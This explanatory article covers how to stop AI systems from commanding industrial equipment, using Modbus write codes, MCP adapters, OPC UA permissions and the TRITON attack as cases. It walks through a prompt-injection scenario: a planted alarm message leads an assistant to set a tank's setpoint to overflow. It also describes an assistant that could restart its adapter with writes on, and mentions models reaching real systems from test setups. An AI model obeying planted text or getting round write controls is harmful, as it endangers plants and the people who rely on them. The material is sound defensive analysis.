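# Keeping an AI system unable to command industrial equipment by design of the connection, not by permission

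## How industrial equipment takes commands, and what it means to have no write path

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the breakers of a power grid or the ventilation of an office block. Early OT was isolated from other networks and ran its own protocols on special hardware. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, plants have since adopted ordinary computers, operating systems and links to their business networks, and have lost much of that isolation as a result.

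AI systems are among the newer additions to these networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with partners in six other countries, lists many uses that need only measurements, such as predicting when a machine will need repair or flagging an unusual reading. An AI system can do this work without being able to operate anything, and the plant's owner can arrange this in two ways. An access policy is a rule, in software or in procedure, that forbids a write the connection could carry. An architectural restriction is a design in which the connection cannot carry a write, regardless of software settings. The two look alike in daily operation, because measurements arrive and no commands go back, so telling them apart requires knowing how a command reaches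 a machine.

### One pump, one sensor, one controller

For example, a pump fills a water tank four metres tall, and a town draws water from it. A sensor measures the water level and sends the measurement to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators by a stored program. An actuator is a device that acts on the physical process, such as a valve, a motor or a breaker. In this example, the actuator is the pump. The PLC also holds a setpoint, the target value it is meant to maintain, say 3.0 metres.

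The program can be very short. If *h* is the measured level, *s* the setpoint and *d* a margin of 0.2 metres, the PLC starts the pump when *h* < *s* − *d*, stops it when *h* > *s* + *d*, and otherwise leaves it as it is. So the pump starts at 2.8 metres and stops at 3.2, and the margin keeps the motor from switching on and off every few seconds. Engineers call this a closed loop because the output (water from the pump) changes the next input (the level). According to NIST, the cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

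In normal operation, only the PLC commands the pump. A person who wants more water in the tank changes *s*. If somebody enters 4.5 metres, the PLC, following its program, runs the pump until the tank overflows. CISA's *Defending OT Operations Against Ongoing Pro-Russia Hacktivist Activity* (2024) describes similar incidents at American waterworks in early 2024, in which intruders raised setpoints to their maximum, turned off alarms and changed passwords to lock the operators out. Pumps ran beyond their normal limits and some tanks overflowed slightly, but most of the plants switched to manual control and soon recovered.

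Those intruders worked through the operator screen, or human-machine interface (HMI), from which staff watch and command equipment. Two other machines are usually used alongside a PLC. The historian is a database that stores the plant's measurements over time, and the engineering workstation is the computer on which engineers write the controller's program and load it. In a typical small layout that NIST describes, the PLC's programming interface is on the workstation, which shares a local network with the historian.

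Larger systems use the same arrangement over longer distances. A control centre polls its field sites for data at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, and sends them new setpoints as needed. Setpoints can also come from other machines. In nested control loops, one loop calculates a value that the next uses as its target, so a number sent over a cable as a measurement can be received as a command.

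Engineers commonly sort this equipment by the Purdue model, which ranks machines by their distance from the physical process. The levels below follow *Threat-Based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Srinivasan and Karimi, 2025), and the right-hand column applies them to the tank.

| Level | What stands there | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Level sensor, pump |
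| 1 | Controllers | PLC |
| 2 | Local supervision | Operator screen |
| 3 | Site operations | Historian, engineering workstation |
| DMZ | Buffer network between plant and outside networks | Shared copy of the historian |
| 4 | Business network of the site | Planning, work orders |
| 5 | Company-wide network | Email, internet access |

The borders between levels are a matter of convention. Manufacturing execution systems, the software that manages production orders, are at level 4 in this version and at level 3 in CISA's table. More importantly, a system's level does not determine whether it can influence the levels below. NIST reproduces an architecture for internet-connected industry in which the enterprise tier, at the top, issues control commands to the tiers beneath it. CISA notes that large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant.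 The design of that export then determines whether anything can travel back down.

### Why a reader can usually write

Modbus, a protocol that industry has used since 1979, illustrates the difficulty. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006), since superseded by V1.1b3, defines an exchange in which one device, the client, sends a request and another, the server, carries it out and replies. At the waterworks the PLC is the server, so a program must send a message into the PLC to read the water level.

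The first byte of the request proper is a function code, which specifies the kind of action the server should perform. The codes act mainly on coils, which are single bits, and registers, which are 16-bit numbers. Code 1 reads coils, code 2 discrete inputs, code 3 holding registers and code 4 input registers. Code 5 writes one coil and code 15 writes several. Code 6 writes one register and code 16 writes several. Code 22 changes selected bits of a register, code 23 writes and reads registers in one exchange, and code 21 writes records into a file. *Modbus details*, part of the documentation for the MinimalModbus programming library, gives a digital output as the typical use of a coil and a setting parameter as one use of a holding register. In the tank example, a coil might switch the pump and a holding register might contain the setpoint.

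Suppose the setpoint is stored at address 10, in centimetres. In hexadecimal, the request `03 00 0A 00 01` reads one register, starting at address 10, and `06 00 0A 00 01` writes the value 1 to that register. The requests differ only in the first byte, the function code, which determines whether the last two bytes are the number of registers to read or the value to write. The second request would lower the target water level to one centimetre, so the PLC would leave the pump off while the town drained the tank.

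A server that follows the Modbus specification checks that it supports the function code, that the address exists and that the data are valid, and then carries out the request. None of these checks concerns who sent it. The protocol marks two of its four data tables, discrete inputs and input registers, as read-only. But Modbus-IDA calls it acceptable and very common for a device to map all four tables to the same memory, so a value that is read-only through one function code may be writable through another.

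A "read-only" Modbus client is therefore a program that sends only reading codes over a connection that would also carry code 6. The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* describe a secure variant that encrypts the messages and uses certificates to authenticate both ends. This helps a great deal against strangers, but the link still carries messages both ways. Michaelides, Lenz and colleagues (2024) observe in *Secure integration of 5G in industrial networks* that industrial networks often go without encryption and integrity protection because both add delay.

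### What counts as a write

MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, divides control-system traffic into two types in *Unauthorized Message*. Reporting messages contain telemetry, the measurements and status data that equipment sends out. Command messages instruct devices how to operate. The division is useful, but much of what can move a machine does not look like a command.

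The obvious commands are orders to actuators, such as starting a pump or opening a breaker. MITRE records that intruders in Dallas sent command messages that set off tornado sirens across the city when no tornado was coming.

Changes to setpoints and other parameters act more slowly but can have as much effect. MITRE's *Impair Process Control* gives the example of a program that runs a motor for a set number of seconds. That number is a parameter, and changing it changes how long the motor runs without altering the program. The malware FrostyGoop altered holding registers on heating controllers in the Ukrainian city of Lviv, and MITRE's *Detection of Modify Parameter* (2025) reports that the resulting outage lasted two days.

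The controller's program and firmware also belong on the list, since they determine how the controller responds to every later measurement. So do alarm and protection settings. Changing an alarm limit doesn't move any equipment by itself, but it can remove the warning that would have prompted someone to step in. Intruders who reached operator screens through poorly secured remote-access connections disabled alarms, changed instrument settings and restarted or shut down devices, according to CISA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025).

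The kind of write path that designers most easily overlook is a table or file that the controller later reads. Suppose an AI system at the waterworks forecasts demand and saves a pumping schedule in a database, so that the pump can run on cheap night-time electricity. At midnight a script copies the schedule into the PLC. The AI now sets the pump's hours, although it has never sent a message to the PLC, has no account on it and may not be on the same network.

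### Reachability

Because writes can travel by such detours, one has to inspect the whole system, not just the link between the AI and the PLC. A directed graph is a convenient way to do this. It has a node for each person and for every component that can hold or pass on information: the AI system, each database and script, the operator screen, the workstation, the PLC, its program, its settings, and the pump. An arrow runs from one node to another wherever something the first sends out can change what the second holds or does.

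A write path is a chain of arrows in the drawing that leads from the AI system to an actuator, setpoint, controller program or protective setting without passing through a person. If there is no write path, the AI can't change anything in the plant unless a person acts. Chains that pass through a person, especially the operator who reads the AI's output, remain in the drawing and need separate examination.

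*T* includes more than actuators because of the alarm limit. Setpoints and programs lead to the pump anyway, but the alarm limit's route to the pump runs through the alarm and then the operator. A test that looked only for unattended routes to the pump would therefore pass a system in which the AI could silence the alarm.

The arrows show the direction of influence, which may differ from the purpose of a link. If a PLC sends its measurements to a historian and the AI reads a copy from there, all the arrows point away from the equipment. If a Modbus client polls the PLC, there is an arrow in each direction, because the client has to send a request before the PLC answers.

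Whether that inward arrow can carry a write depends on which of two graphs we draw. Let *E*₁ be the set of write-carrying arrows that the present settings allow, and *E*₂ the set that the installed hardware could carry under some choice of settings. An access policy leaves no path from *A* to *T* in *E*₁, but one remains in *E*₂. An architectural restriction leaves no path in either set. Since every arrow in *E*₁ is also in *E*₂, a plant with no path in *E*₂ has none in *E*₁, but the reverse does not hold.

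Few plants have a complete drawing of *E*₂, but a practical substitute is to ask whether allowing a write would require changing a setting or changing the hardware. The restriction is a policy if an administrator could open the route from a keyboard, and architectural if somebody would have to go to the cabinet and fit a cable or swap a device. The distinction matters because software can alter settings. A faulty update could do this, as could an intruder with an administrator's password, or the AI system itself if it has sufficient rights on the computer that stores them.

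Some devices block one kind of write but accept another, so each kind has to be checked separately. Many PLCs have a key switch that someone must turn by hand, and NIST advises plants to leave it in the "Run" position except while an engineer is programming. But the switch typically protects the program and not the setpoints, which operators need to adjust while the plant runs. A manufacturer may also leave write functions out of a device altogether, but this is as good as a hardware block only if nobody can load new firmware over the same link.

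### Six restrictions, from weakest to strongest

The same question yields a ranking of the common restrictions by how much it takes to undo them.

| Restriction | What keeps the write out | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The model's compliance | The model's behaviour on one occasion |
| Tool list | No write function among those the model can call | A line of configuration, or another program within the model's reach |
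| Credentials | The receiving device refuses an account without write rights | The account's role, or possession of a better password |
| Firewall rule | A device on the route discards write requests | The rule, or a flaw in the firewall's software |
| One-way hardware | The link has no means of carrying a signal inward | The device or the cabling |
| No connection | There is no link | Somebody builds one, or carries data in by hand |

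An instruction such as "never change a setpoint" works only if the model follows it. The model can misread the instruction, or it can treat text in the data it reads as a new instruction. The second problem is called prompt injection, and CISA counts it among the cybersecurity risks specific to AI. Restricting the model's tools is more reliable, because a model that has only a "read level" function cannot call "write setpoint", whatever mistake it makes. This protection no longer holds if the model can also run its own code on a machine with a route to the PLC.

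When commands require credentials, the equipment or a gateway in front of it refuses unauthorized commands, instead of the AI. This depends on equipment that requires credentials, and plain Modbus does not. Where passwords exist, they are often poor. The intruders described in the 2025 advisory typically got in with default or weak passwords, or found no password.

Firewall rules vary more than the table's single row shows. Modbus over ordinary networks uses port 502 for both reads and writes, so a rule that opens the port allows both. To allow reads but block writes, the firewall must inspect each message's function code. A careful rule allows only the few reading codes. A rule that blocks only the known writing codes leaves a gap, because the specification reserves codes 65 to 72 and 100 to 110 for user-defined functions, which could include writes.

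In a push-based architecture, the plant sends data out and the AI has no standing access into the plant. This improves on polling because it removes the need for requests into the plant. Over an ordinary network connection, the protection still depends on software, as firewall rules do, because acknowledgements have to come back and software limits the return traffic to them. The protection becomes part of the connection's design when the data pass through a data diode, a hardware link that can carry data in only one direction.

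Having no connection at all is the strongest restriction, but it also prevents the AI from monitoring the equipment, and it can still fail. Stuxnet, the malware that ruined centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, entered by USB stick, which was an arrow missing from the graph. Michaelides and colleagues treat the episode as proof that isolation alone does not work.

The ranking does not measure how often each restriction fails in practice. A well-maintained firewall may protect a plant better than a data diode alongside a forgotten modem. Forgotten modems are a realistic worry because field sites often have remote access for diagnostics and repair, usually over a separate line, as NIST notes.

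### The case for each approach

Those who prefer access policies argue first that plants need connected networks. Srinivasan and Karimi report that physically separate safety systems are in decline, partly because they cannot exchange data with the rest of the plant, while integrated ones save money by sharing equipment. Michaelides and colleagues go further, saying that isolation is no longer viable for factories that depend on cloud computing and links between sites. Policies are also adjustable. An owner can grant one engineer write access for an afternoon, give each role only the rights it requires, or let an AI system change a single setpoint within fixed limits once it has proved reliable. Some processes move too fast for people to control reliably, and an owner who rules out every write path gives up any benefit from letting an AI control them.

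The argument for architectural restriction starts with how OT ages. NIST puts the working life of such equipment at 10 to 15 years and sometimes more. Updates wait for outages planned days or weeks ahead, and many systems run on unsupported operating systems. A rule enforced in software is reliable only if that software stays sound for all those years and through every change of staff. A one-way link doesn't depend on software staying sound, and an inspector can check it without knowing anything about the AI model at the other end. Its advocates accept that it blocks useful commands as well as harmful ones.

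Srinivasan and Karimi describe the spread of integrated safety systems, in which an attacker who gains access to the control network may also be able to reach the safety system. Remote access increases that risk. NIST recommends using both firewalls and one-way gateways, in layers, so that no single failure gives an attacker access to the plant. It also asks owners to consider where they need physical separation and where logical separation is enough.

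## Write permissions set in software: connectors between language models and controllers

A language model produces text, but a PLC accepts only messages in an industrial protocol, so the model needs a connector, or adapter, even to read a water level. Because the model's requests pass through the connector, it is a convenient place to control writes. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype set of adapters in enough detail to follow a request from an operator's sentence to a controller's register.

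The prototype uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers an assistant a list of tools, each with a name and a fixed input format. The assistant picks a tool from the list and calls it. A developer can therefore write one adapter for Modbus and use it with any assistant that supports MCP.

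Xavier and colleagues built adapters for ten industrial protocols and tested three of them. The Modbus adapter has 17 tools, the OPC UA adapter has seven, and the MQTT adapter has 15. An OPC UA server presents the plant as a tree of named variables that clients can browse. In MQTT, devices publish messages to a central broker, which forwards them to every program that has subscribed.

### From a sentence to a register

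Suppose an operator at the waterworks asks an assistant to raise the tank's target level to 3.2 metres. As before, address 10 in the PLC holds this setpoint in centimetres. The request passes through four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What could stop the write |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The model chooses a writing tool and fills in address 10 and value 320 | The model's own judgement |
| Adapter | The adapter checks that writes are on and that the value fits in a register | The write switch, or a number that is too large |
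| Protocol client | A software library builds the Modbus request `06 00 0A 01 40` and sends it | A lost connection |
| PLC | The PLC checks the function code, address and data, then stores the number | A code or address that the PLC does not support |

The adapter then returns a result to the assistant in the same format for all three tested protocols. The result includes whether the action succeeded, the data, any error, and details such as timing. If a write is blocked, the error includes the reason, so the assistant can distinguish a forbidden write from a broken connection.

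The write switch for Modbus is `MODBUS_WRITES_ENABLED`, an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to a program at startup). When the switch is off, the adapter rejects calls to its writing tools. The switch is an access policy because it leaves the connection to the controller unchanged. Xavier and colleagues ran read-only and read-write configurations of the adapter against the same simulated device.

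The adapter's check on values is also limited. A Modbus register holds whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, and the adapter rejects anything outside this range, which stops a value of 70,000 from turning into a different number on its way to the PLC. But it accepts a value of 450, which would set a target of 4.5 metres and make the four-metre tank overflow. Someone who knows the tank has to set limits that suit it.

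### What the benchmark tested

Xavier and colleagues ran the adapters against simulated devices on a single computer. The simulated Modbus device has registers for quantities such as valve position and heater power, and it updates once a second, so a change in heater power affects the temperature. A test program, rather than a language model, made the tool calls, which the researchers had fixed in advance as ones an assistant might plausibly make. This kept the unpredictability of a model out of the results.

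The benchmark consists of 870 runs and 2,820 tool calls. All 480 normal runs, covering 16 tasks repeated 30 times each, succeeded. In another 210 runs, the test program made deliberate mistakes, such as reading an address that doesn't exist, and the adapters returned a usable error message each time. A further 120 runs tested simultaneous requests, rapid series of reads and sudden restarts. One of these tasks failed every time because the MQTT adapter didn't reconnect within a second of the broker's restart. The last 60 runs allowed three seconds to reconnect, which was long enough.

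Only one benchmark task directly tested whether an adapter would block a forbidden write. The test program attempted a Modbus write with the write switch off, and the adapter rejected it in all 30 runs. This is good evidence that the check works when the setting is right. No task attempted a forbidden write over OPC UA or MQTT, although Xavier and colleagues say that those adapters also have write switches. Because no model took part, the benchmark doesn't show how an assistant would respond to a rejection, for example whether it would look for another route.

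Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype's write switches are "configuration controls, not authentication". The adapter has no per-user authorization, so it can't accept a write from a shift supervisor and reject the same write from a trainee. It also keeps no audit log. If the waterworks found a setpoint of 450 one morning, the historian might show when the value changed, but the adapter would have no record of whether the assistant changed it or at whose request. For real plants, they recommend separate permissions for each tool, a log of all writes, certificates at both ends of the connection, and human approval for safety-critical writes.

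Other connectors already have some of these features. Industrial-AIOps is an open-source package that connects AI agents to OPC UA, Modbus and several other protocols. Its developers say it has a shared governance and audit engine and extra safeguards on writes. None of its tools can load a program into a PLC. The missing log is therefore a gap in one prototype, and that prototype's developers could add a log without changing the basic design.

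### Access levels on the server

With plain Modbus, the PLC doesn't check who sent a request, so the adapter has to enforce most restrictions on writes. OPC UA lets the owner restrict writes at the plant's end of the connection. Each variable on an OPC UA server has an access level, which specifies whether clients can read it, write it or both. Another attribute, the user access level, specifies what the connected account can do with that variable.

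The simulated OPC UA plant in *IndustriConnect* has eight read-only variables for sensors and six read-write variables for actuators. In a real plant with the same layout, the owner could give the AI system an account that can read all 14 variables and write none, while the operators' accounts could still write the six. If somebody turned on the adapter's write switch, the server would still reject the AI system's writes. To let the system write, they would also need to change the server's settings or obtain an account with write access. If different people administer the adapter and the server, a single mistake is less likely to allow writes through both.

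An OPC UA server may offer methods as well as variables. A method is a function that the server runs at a client's request, and one called "start pump" could switch the pump on even if the pump's variable were read-only to the client. Methods have their own permissions, which the owner also has to set. The simulated plant has five methods, but Xavier and colleagues left them out of the benchmark because the simulation didn't yet run them reliably.

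### Changed settings and shared accounts

A write switch can end up in the wrong position without any attack. An engineer might turn writes on while setting up the system and forget to turn them off, or restore an old configuration that allows them after a computer fails. The adapter would keep delivering measurements, so nobody would have a reason to check the switch until the first unwanted write.

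The equipment's address is also a setting. Xavier and colleagues designed their adapters so that an engineer can develop a task against a simulated device and later point the same tools at a real one. The engineer can then check that the adapter rejects forbidden writes before any equipment is at risk, but a harmless test write and a real one may differ only in a line of configuration. In 2026, AI developers disclosed cases in which models reached real organizations from test systems that relied on configuration for isolation.

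Like a restricted tool list, the switch offers little protection if the assistant can also run commands on the same computer, since it could restart the adapter with writes on or bypass it. The switch protects much better when the adapter runs on a separate machine where the assistant has no account, and only that machine can reach the PLC.

Some evidence suggests that organizations manage such permissions badly. Sean Tufts of Claroty, a company that sells OT security, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that many AI-related breaches come from misconfigured access permissions or unmanaged programming interfaces. The article also cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of organizations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those organizations lacked proper access controls for AI. These breaches happened in business systems. We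 can't tell how much the missing controls contributed without knowing how many of the other organizations also lacked them.

A shared account causes a different problem. In *IndustriConnect*, every tool call runs with the rights of the adapter's process. If a technician connects the adapter to the OPC UA server with an engineering account, because nobody has created a read-only one yet, everyone who can type a request to the assistant gets an engineer's rights over the plant. The server's user access levels no longer help, because every request reaches the server through the same account.

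Accounts that work in both the business network and the plant are a common weakness even without AI. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organization, surveyed nearly 700 professionals for its 2026 report on industrial security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026), 31% cited the compromise of shared credentials or identities, which tied with ransomware as the most frequent type of incident. An AI connector with a broad account adds another account that intruders would want to steal.

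### An alarm message that works as an instruction

Prompt injection can work even when every setting is correct and no engineering password has been stolen. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one body of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Plants contain plenty of text that could reach a model, such as alarm messages, device names and tag descriptions (short labels, attached to most measurements, that tell staff what each one refers to). Engineers wrote these texts for people to read, and until recently no machine would have acted on their meaning.

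Suppose the waterworks leaves Modbus writes on because operators sometimes ask the assistant to adjust a setpoint. A contractor has an account on the alarm system that can only edit alarm messages. An intruder steals this account and adds a sentence to the message of a routine low-level alarm. The sentence reads like part of a maintenance procedure and calls for a target level of 4.5 metres.

The next morning, an operator asks the assistant for a summary of the night's alarms. The assistant fetches the messages with a reading tool, including the altered one. If the model treats the added sentence as part of its task, it calls the writing tool with address 10 and value 450. The adapter confirms that writes are enabled and that the value fits in a register, then sends the request. The PLC stores the new setpoint and runs the pump until the tank overflows. The operator receives the summary,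 which may not mention the change.

The intruder could edit text but had no right to change a setpoint. The assistant did have that right, so the injection let the intruder command the pump through it. An intruder who could already write to the PLC would gain little by going through the assistant, except perhaps some concealment. The danger therefore depends on how many people and devices can get text to the model but have fewer rights than it does. MQTT needs particular care because any device that can publish to a topic can send text to every subscriber.

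Turning off the write switch would stop this attack at the adapter. Per-user authorization might not, because the operator who asked for the summary is allowed to change setpoints and the write would go out in that operator's name. Requiring a person's approval would work if the operator wondered why an alarm summary needed a new setpoint. A simpler remedy is to use two assistants, one that reads alarms and has no write tools, and one that adjusts setpoints and never receives free text from the plant. An audit log would help investigators trace the write back to the alarm, but it would not prevent the overflow.

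Xavier and colleagues name prompt injection as a risk of giving an assistant tools that can write. Their benchmark can't show how often a model would obey planted instructions. The rate is likely to vary with the model and the wording, and an attacker can try many wordings. An owner who relies on the model to ignore such instructions would need to retest it after every update.

### How many AI systems can write back

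Survey evidence suggests that many owners don't know whether their AI systems have a write path. In a separate 2026 SANS survey on AI threats to industrial systems, 37% of organizations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimization or process control, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Of the AI deployments already in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure about another 26%, so they could rule out a write path for at most 48%.

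In the SANS report, Michael Hoffman attributes part of this uncertainty to the number of companies involved. In a typical system, one company supplies the AI, another hosts it in the cloud, and a third makes the automation equipment. None of them documents whether the whole system can send commands. The AI company may know only that its software delivers results to a cloud service, while the equipment maker may know only that its equipment accepts settings from that service. Each would describe its own part correctly, but the owner would still have a write path that no one had documented.

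These percentages call for some caution. Help Net Security gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the questions. "Data or commands" is a broad category that could include a label on an operator screen as well as a setpoint. SANS also had a commercial partner, OPSWAT. SANS's webcast page, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), lists an OPSWAT marketing director as Hoffman's co-presenter. OPSWAT sells data diodes, so it benefits if plant owners worry about connections that carry data both ways. The figures may still be right, but independent confirmation would be valuable.

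Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 11.9% of respondents to a Takepoint Research survey had drawn up and reviewed a formal map of the AI-driven decisions that could directly affect equipment, safety systems or the plant's ability to keep running. Nozomi and BlastWave, which sponsored the survey, sell OT security, and the survey mainly concerned AI for defending plants. Even so, the low figure is surprising, because mapping these decisions takes staff time but no special equipment.

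### The case for permissions in software

Owners can add software permissions, such as a write switch or a read-only account, to equipment already in place. In the benchmark, the adapter typically took 1.3 milliseconds to reject a forbidden write. Network rules can also cover many systems at once. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, recommends the ISA/IEC 62443 standards, under which owners divide a plant into zones and allow only explicitly approved communication between them. He told Food Engineering that a plant that follows these standards should have little risk from embedded AI. His claim is plausible for AI software that tries to contact an outside service without approval, but less convincing for the altered alarm message, because every step in that example used a connection the owner had approved.

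Permissions can also control access much more finely than a cable can. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lotto, Brighente and Conti, 2026) takes this idea furthest. Under zero trust, a system checks every request on its merits, even one from inside the network. Lotto and colleagues define five modes and separate the path that carries commands from the path that carries telemetry, so that an owner can restrict one and leave the other open.

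| Mode | Remote commands | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything that ordinary policy allows | All available |
| Guarded | Only within limits, for example on value or rate | Available, but with less influence on automated decisions |
| Observation-only | None | A selection stays available for monitoring, with little or no automated influence |
| Safe-local | Few or none, while local protection keeps working | Only what reporting, validation and recovery require |
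| Isolated | None, apart from protected recovery actions | None, apart from protected recovery data |

Lotto and colleagues wrote about suspicious devices in general, but their observation-only mode also describes well an AI system that watches a plant without operating it. They define so many modes because a restriction can itself do harm. Blocking a suspicious connection in an office delays somebody a little, but in a plant it may remove a measurement that the operators need or a command that keeps the process stable.

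Their system first excludes every combination of modes that would break a hard limit. From the rest it chooses the one that minimizes

λ₁*R* + λ₂*C* + λ₃*H* + λ₄*S*,

where *R* is the cyber risk that remains, *C* is the loss of normal operation, *H* is the physical harm that the restriction itself causes and *S* is the cost of switching modes. The weights λ express the owner's priorities. To calculate *H*, the system predicts the physical harm under the restriction and subtracts the harm under a fixed reference response, such as imposing no further restriction. It counts negative results as zero and takes the expected value. A restriction that happens to reduce physical harm therefore earns no credit in *H*.

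Lotto and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated power grid with 30 nodes, six controllable generators and 55 measurement points, some of which an attacker could falsify. With no restrictions, the attacker controlled an average of 9.0% of the measurement points, and 69.9% of the attacks got past error detection and distorted the picture of the grid. With graduated modes for telemetry, these figures fell to 1.4% and 6.1%. A cruder policy that isolated suspicious points did slightly better, at 1.3% and 5.0%. The graduated modes kept 98.6% of the telemetry available, compared with 98.1% under the cruder policy, which is a small gain for the added complexity, at least in this grid.

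The simulation also supports the claim that blocking commands can do harm. At each of three levels of demand, it compared 8,000 decisions under restricted commands with the same requests unrestricted. The restricted grid broke a hard limit 15, 18 and 23 times as demand rose, and the unrestricted grid never did. At the highest demand, the cause was surplus power, with at least one generator holding its previous output because its mode rejected remote commands. These failures occurred in fewer than 0.3% of decisions, though, and on a grid that depends on central commands. At the waterworks, the PLC controls the pump by itself, so denying write access to an AI system that only forecasts demand removes nothing the pump needs.

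The results give less support to the idea that software can choose well among the modes. The simplest version of *H* never changed a decision. A more elaborate version, which predicted how the grid would respond over the next few seconds, changed 92 of 8,000 decisions. The outcome was better in 40 of those cases, worse in 49 and the same in three. Lotto and colleagues therefore claim only that a system can represent these trade-offs and record them for inspection.

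For each decision, the design stores the evidence, the alternatives, the limits that applied and the modes chosen, so an inspector could later establish why an AI system had write access at a given time. Permissions are also easy to reverse, which is useful when an engineer needs temporary access but dangerous when somebody restores access out of habit. Lotto and colleagues address this by treating any restoration of authority as a new decision, which may require fresh evidence and a waiting period. These controls are still software, so an intruder who controls the program that assigns the modes can put a device back into full mode.

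A ban on commands could still let an AI system write measurements that a controller acts on. In the simulated grid, the attacker sends no commands but feeds false measurements to a program that estimates the state of the grid, and the control system acts on the estimate. Something similar could happen at the waterworks if the level sensor failed and an AI system supplied an estimated level instead. An estimate of 2.5 metres would make the PLC start the pump even if the tank were full. An owner who denies an AI system every command therefore also has to check whether any controller uses the system's output as a measurement.

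## Protections on the equipment itself: the 2017 TRITON attack and the 2026 laboratory tests

Even if a command gets past every check on the network, protections on the equipment itself may stop it from taking effect. A controller can have a key that locks its program, a motor can have a switch that takes it off remote control, and a separate safety system can shut down a process that has become dangerous. Some of these protections depend on software as much as a write switch in a connector's settings does, although they look more solid because people can touch many of them.

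### Why safety systems are separate

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a set of sensors, controllers and actuators that brings a process to a safe state when normal control fails to do so. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) describes SIS controllers as similar to ordinary PLCs but designed to be reliable and to fail in ways that engineers have planned for. They often have several main processors and constantly check themselves, their inputs and their outputs for faults.

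At the waterworks, a very small safety system could consist of a second level sensor and a second controller that cuts power to the pump when the water reaches 3.6 metres. If somebody sets the target level to 4.5 metres, the PLC keeps the pump running past its usual limit, and the safety controller stops it when the water is 40 centimetres below the rim. It does this whether the bad setpoint came from an operator, an intruder or an AI system.

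The arrangement is most valuable if the two controllers fail independently. Let *P*(*C*) be the probability that normal control drives the process into danger in a given year, and *P*(*S* | *C*) the probability that the safety system then fails to act. The probability of an accident is

*P*(*C*) × *P*(*S* | *C*).

With made-up values of 0.1 and 0.01, this comes to 0.001, or one accident in a thousand years on average. If the same event disables both controllers, *P*(*S* | *C*) is close to 1 and the plant would have an accident about every ten years. An intruder on a network that both controllers share could cause such an event.

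Srinivasan and Karimi distinguish four designs by how much the two systems share. In an air-gapped design, each has its own controller and network, with no link between them. An interfaced design adds a data connection between the controllers, usually a simple serial link. In an integrated design, the separate controllers share a network and sometimes an engineering workstation. In a common design, one controller does both jobs.

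### The key on the TRITON controllers

In mid-November 2017, the security company Dragos discovered malware, known as TRITON, TRISIS or HatMan, that targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) places the victim in the Middle East, and lecture notes from LMU (2026) identify the site as a petrochemical plant. According to Srinivasan and Karimi, the intruders came through the victim's business network and gained remote access to the safety system's engineering workstation. The attack ended when the safety system shut down, which the intruders had apparently not intended.

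CISA thinks it very likely that somebody had also developed a tool to disrupt the plant's normal control system at the same time, though no such tool was known when CISA published its analysis. The two attacks together would have raised both factors in the accident formula.

Like many PLCs, Triconex controllers have a key switch. Cisco notes that the controller accepts new programs only when the key is in the PROGRAM position, not in others such as RUN. The malware had to load its code as a new program, so the key must have been in PROGRAM. Either engineers were working on the system or nobody had turned the key back.

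Staff could probably have stopped this attack at the outset by turning the key to RUN. But CISA found that once the malware had altered the controller's firmware, the controller accepted the intruders' commands "regardless of key switch position", so an engineer who became suspicious and turned the key at that point would not have locked them out.

CISA doesn't describe the wiring behind the key, but its finding shows that turning the key to RUN left the path from the network into the controller's memory physically intact. If the key had broken that path, altered firmware could not have restored it. The firmware must therefore have checked the key's position and blocked new programs in RUN until the malware changed the firmware.

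This complicates the practical test of asking whether someone could lift a restriction from a keyboard or would have to go to the cabinet. The mode key seems to pass because only a person at the cabinet can turn it, but a physical switch is still an access policy if its effect depends on software. Once the intruders had changed that software, they didn't need to turn the key.

Requiring the key can still be a good policy. Unlike a password, it required someone to act at the cabinet before the controller would accept a new program. The altered firmware was also only a copy in the controller's working memory, so a full reset would have removed it. But the key couldn't protect against a flaw in the firmware that enforced it. Dragos at first reported that the malware exploited no flaw in Schneider's products. Schneider's own investigation then found one in the controller's firmware, according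 to Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*. An owner who followed every instruction in the manual might still not have known about the flaw.

The controllers could also restrict connections by network address, and later models could check that a program carried a valid digital signature. Both protections depend on the engineering workstation being secure, and the intruders controlled it. CISA judged these protections ineffective against such an attack and advised owners to keep intruders from reaching the controllers.

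A mode key may also protect only part of a device. In Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)*, Reid Wightman reports that the RUN position usually prevents changes to the safety system but doesn't protect its network card, which runs its own software. Schneider had already fixed the card's flaws in newer versions without documenting them, so owners of older equipment had little reason to think an update mattered for security. Wightman expects other makes with add-on network cards to have similar problems.

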